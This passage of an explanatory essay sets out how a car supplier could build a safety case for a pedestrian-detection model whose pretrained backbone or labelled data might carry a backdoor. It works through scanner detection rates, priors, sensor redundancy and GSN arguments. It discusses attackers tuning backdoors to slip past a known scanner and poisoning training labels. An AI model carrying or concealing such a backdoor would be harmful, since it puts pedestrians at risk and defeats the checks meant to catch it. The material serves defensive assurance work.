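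Now suppose the attackers knew the scanner and adjusted their backdoors until it detected only 10% of them. Then 900 backdoored detectors pass, and the probability that a detector with a clean scan is backdoored is about 1 in 1,055. The scan has barely lowered that probability, although its report looks the same.

If only half the attackers had prepared, 50 ordinary backdoors and 450 prepared ones would pass, and the probability would be about 1 in 1,900. Scanning again with the same tool would remove few of the remaining backdoors. A different scanner that nobody had prepared for could help much more. If it also caught 90% of backdoors and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, it would reduce the probability from 1 in 1,055 to about 1 in 10,000.

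If the scanner detects 90% of backdoors, it flags 900 backdoored detectors and 49,950 clean ones, so only about one in 57 flagged detectors has a backdoor. A supplier whose detector is flagged should therefore investigate before accusing the backbone's publisher.

### Where the starting probability could come from

The result depends heavily on the probability before the scan, known as the prior.

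| Prior | After a clean scan with 90% detection | After a clean scan with 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 106 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,055 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 105,600 |

Incident records are not enough to determine which row applies. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model, but he restricts this finding to the sources he reviewed. Calculating a rate from it would require knowing how many models had been examined well enough to find a backdoor.

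Suppose investigators had examined 200 popular backbones that thoroughly and found nothing. The formula that Werling and colleagues use would then give a failure probability of 1/202. That result depends heavily on the formula's starting assumption that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which gives one half when no backbones have been examined. A different starting assumption could easily change the result by a factor of ten.

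The ratings in a TARA don't supply a prior either, since they describe how easy an attack would be for someone who tries. The prior therefore has to come from expert judgement. The supplier could ask several people, including some outsiders, to estimate a range for the prior for each source of data or weights, and then carry the whole range through the calculation.

Provenance evidence helps set the prior probability that a pretrained model is compromised. An expert can reasonably choose a lower prior for a backbone that the supplier trained itself on recordings from its own fleet than for a file from an unknown account. A valid signature from the expected publisher makes a swapped file less likely, but it does not change the chance that the publisher's training images were poisoned. Signatures and audit trails mainly affect the prior, and screening affects how far the probability moves from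 there, so a safety case would be wrong to treat them as two independent proofs of the same thing.

### Can security evidence support a safety argument?

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argue that engineers can no longer treat safety and security as separate disciplines. They start from a structured safety case and examine how security might affect it. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues go further and call a safety demonstration "incomplete and unconvincing" unless it considers security. To apply the method to the pedestrian detector, the team would go through the safety case claim by claim. Where the case relies on correct test labels, for example, the team would ask who could make them wrong.

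Not every security problem is a safety problem, but *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, explains that a security issue may defeat a safety argument. A shared password at the labelling firm injures nobody, but it means the audit trail no longer shows who removed a bounding box, so any safety claim that relied on the audit trail loses its support.

Companies can also keep the safety and security arguments separate. In Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework, outlined in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), each discipline does its own assurance work and the two exchange information at set points. The paper's reason is that their principles and standards differ so much that the two sides struggle to discuss risk in common terms. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases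 for Automotive Systems* (2024) adds the practical reason that safety information is usually widely accessible while threat analyses are sensitive. Separation seems better for a supply chain because the supplier can give the carmaker a full safety argument and keep its list of weak points in a separate security case, provided that the safety argument identifies every security claim it relies on.

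A more basic objection is that an intelligent adversary makes a probability meaningless. Unlike a natural hazard, a dishonest publisher can read about a scanner and train a model to evade it. A detection rate of 90% therefore describes past attackers, and may stop being true once it is published. Matsuoka also declines to multiply the conditions for an attack into a probability, but for a different reason. He writes about language-model agents, where researchers have measured the steps of an attack on incompatible scales and in different environments. He adds that evidence for every step shows only that each one is feasible, because a step's success rate may change when an attacker combines it with others.

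The objection is right that a safety case should not present "1 in 9,500" as a measured failure rate. But a carmaker that releases the car has accepted some likelihood of tampering, whether or not it wrote one down, and the calculation still helps compare controls. For instance, it shows that keeping the scanning method secret from the publisher can matter more than running a second scan.

### Assuming the worst about the camera

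A carmaker can avoid much of this dispute by assuming the backdoor exists and asking what the rest of the car would do. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, so their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 91,000 encounters.

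Suppose that a trigger blinds the first sensor every time. The car now brakes only if both of the others work, and the probability that at least one misses is

2/1,002 + 3/1,002 − (2/1,002 × 3/1,002) ≈ 1/200.

The risk to the person with the bag is about 450 times higher than before, but the car still brakes in 199 out of 200 encounters. This estimate doesn't require guessing how likely the attack is. Matsuoka recommends a similar approach for software agents, where one reliable control outside the model can block a harmful action however the attacker got in.

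The figures are illustrative, and the estimate is weak because an attacker who chooses the bag can also choose where to put it, such as beside a metal post where the radar performs badly. The carmaker should therefore measure the other sensors in the worst conditions someone could plausibly arrange. It also has to show that the same attacker could not corrupt them. Werling and colleagues base their independence assumption on different kinds of sensor and independent training datasets. That basis would be much weaker if one firm labelled all three datasets.

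### An argument for the pedestrian detector

Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example argument. According to ISO's contents list, a separate clause covers an argument's context, its categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the result. Hawkins's public example builds such an argument in five fragments, which cover the system's safety requirements, the machine-learning requirements, the data, the model and its verification. AMLAS, the method Borg and colleagues followed for their simulated braking system, has similar stages.

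Neither example has a branch for tampering. The table outlines one that a supplier and carmaker could add. The branch's top claim is that the risk of tampering causing a missed pedestrian is acceptably low for one weights file in one type of car.

| Stage | Supporting claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One labeller could not have left out several hundred boxes unnoticed | Personal accounts, audit trail, random relabelling compared across labellers | A few dozen omissions might be enough, or several labellers might cooperate |
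| Model | The supplier built on the backbone it examined, from the publisher it expected | Signature, stored copy, record of the training run | The publisher may have trained on poisoned images |
| Verification | An assessor searched the compressed detector for listed triggers and found none | Scan report, detection rate on planted backdoors | The attacker may have prepared for the scanner or used another kind of trigger |
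| Vehicle | Radar makes the car brake for most pedestrians the camera misses | Track tests with the camera's detections switched off | An attacker can choose a spot where radar is weak |
| Operation | The companies can find and replace an affected file within a stated time | Version records, a rehearsal | Someone may be hurt before anyone suspects an attack |

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) offers a way to make the last column part of the safety argument. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), engineers draw an argument as a diagram of claims, called goals, with links down to the evidence. An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black square on a link or an item of evidence, indicates that a separate argument explains why to trust that link or item.

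The supplier would need two squares for the scan. The square on the report leads to an argument that a competent assessor scanned the right file. The square on the link from the report to the claim leads to an argument, based on the planted backdoors, that this scanner would probably have found the listed triggers.

GSN also lets a reviewer draw a challenge to any part of the argument, and a cross marks a part that the challenge has defeated. SCSC warns that it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the real problem is the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a paper on evading the scanner doesn't make the scan report inaccurate, so the challenge belongs on the link between the report and the conclusion. The supplier might challenge that challenge by replying that the assessor used an unpublished method. If the dispute isn't resolved, the doubt stays visible in the diagram.

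The carmaker should then ask how much of the top claim would still hold if every doubt about the data, the model and the scan were justified. Much of it would in a car with a good radar channel, but if the car brakes on the camera alone, the risk claim would depend on nobody having tried to tamper with the data or the model. In that case, the carmaker should record only the search claim and let whoever approves the release decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

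### What reopens the case

Most of this evidence can lose its value even if the car does not change. ISO/PAS 8800 has headings on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and on re-approval after retraining, but the companies still have to decide which events should trigger an unscheduled review.

| Event | What it undermines | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A paper describes a way past the scanner | The link from the scan report to the search claim | Scan the stored file with another method |
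| A publisher or labelling firm reports an intrusion | The prior, and the claims about data or backbone | Trace the affected images and files |
| The supplier retrains or recompresses the detector | All evidence that applies only to the old file | Repeat the scan and the vehicle tests |
| Missed pedestrians in the field share a visible feature | The risk claim itself | Recreate the scene with and without the feature |

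With the invented numbers used earlier, if a paper lowers the scan's estimated detection rate from 90% to 10%, the probability that the model is compromised despite a clean scan rises from 1 in 9,500 to 1 in 1,055. This happens even though the model in the cars has not changed. An incident can also raise the probability. If the backbone's publisher admits that intruders had access to its training data, and experts raise the prior to one in ten, the probability after a clean scan is about 1 in 87, even with detection at 90%.

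Researchers publish new attacks so often that a supplier can't reopen the safety case for each one. It could ask whether the attack works on this type of network, whether any attacker considered in the TARA has the access it requires, and whether someone could present the trigger on a street. A backdoor that survives the fine-tuning of object detectors and is triggered by a printed patch would justify a review. A backdoor whose trigger has to be added digitally to the whole image probably would not, but the supplier should record why it decided against a review.

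Retraining is easier to handle if the safety case names the model file's digest as context for the top claim. In GSN, that context also applies to every supporting claim, so the old argument does not extend to a new file. Some evidence can be reused, such as an audit of last year's labels if those images are still in the training set, but the new weights need their own scan.

The supplier also has to keep every released weights file, together with the scan settings and the planted test models, for as long as the cars are on the road. Otherwise it can't apply a better scanner to the detectors already in use. If a review finds a problem, the obvious emergency measure is to return the cars to the previous version. That only helps if the previous version came from a different backbone, so the carmaker should check this in advance.
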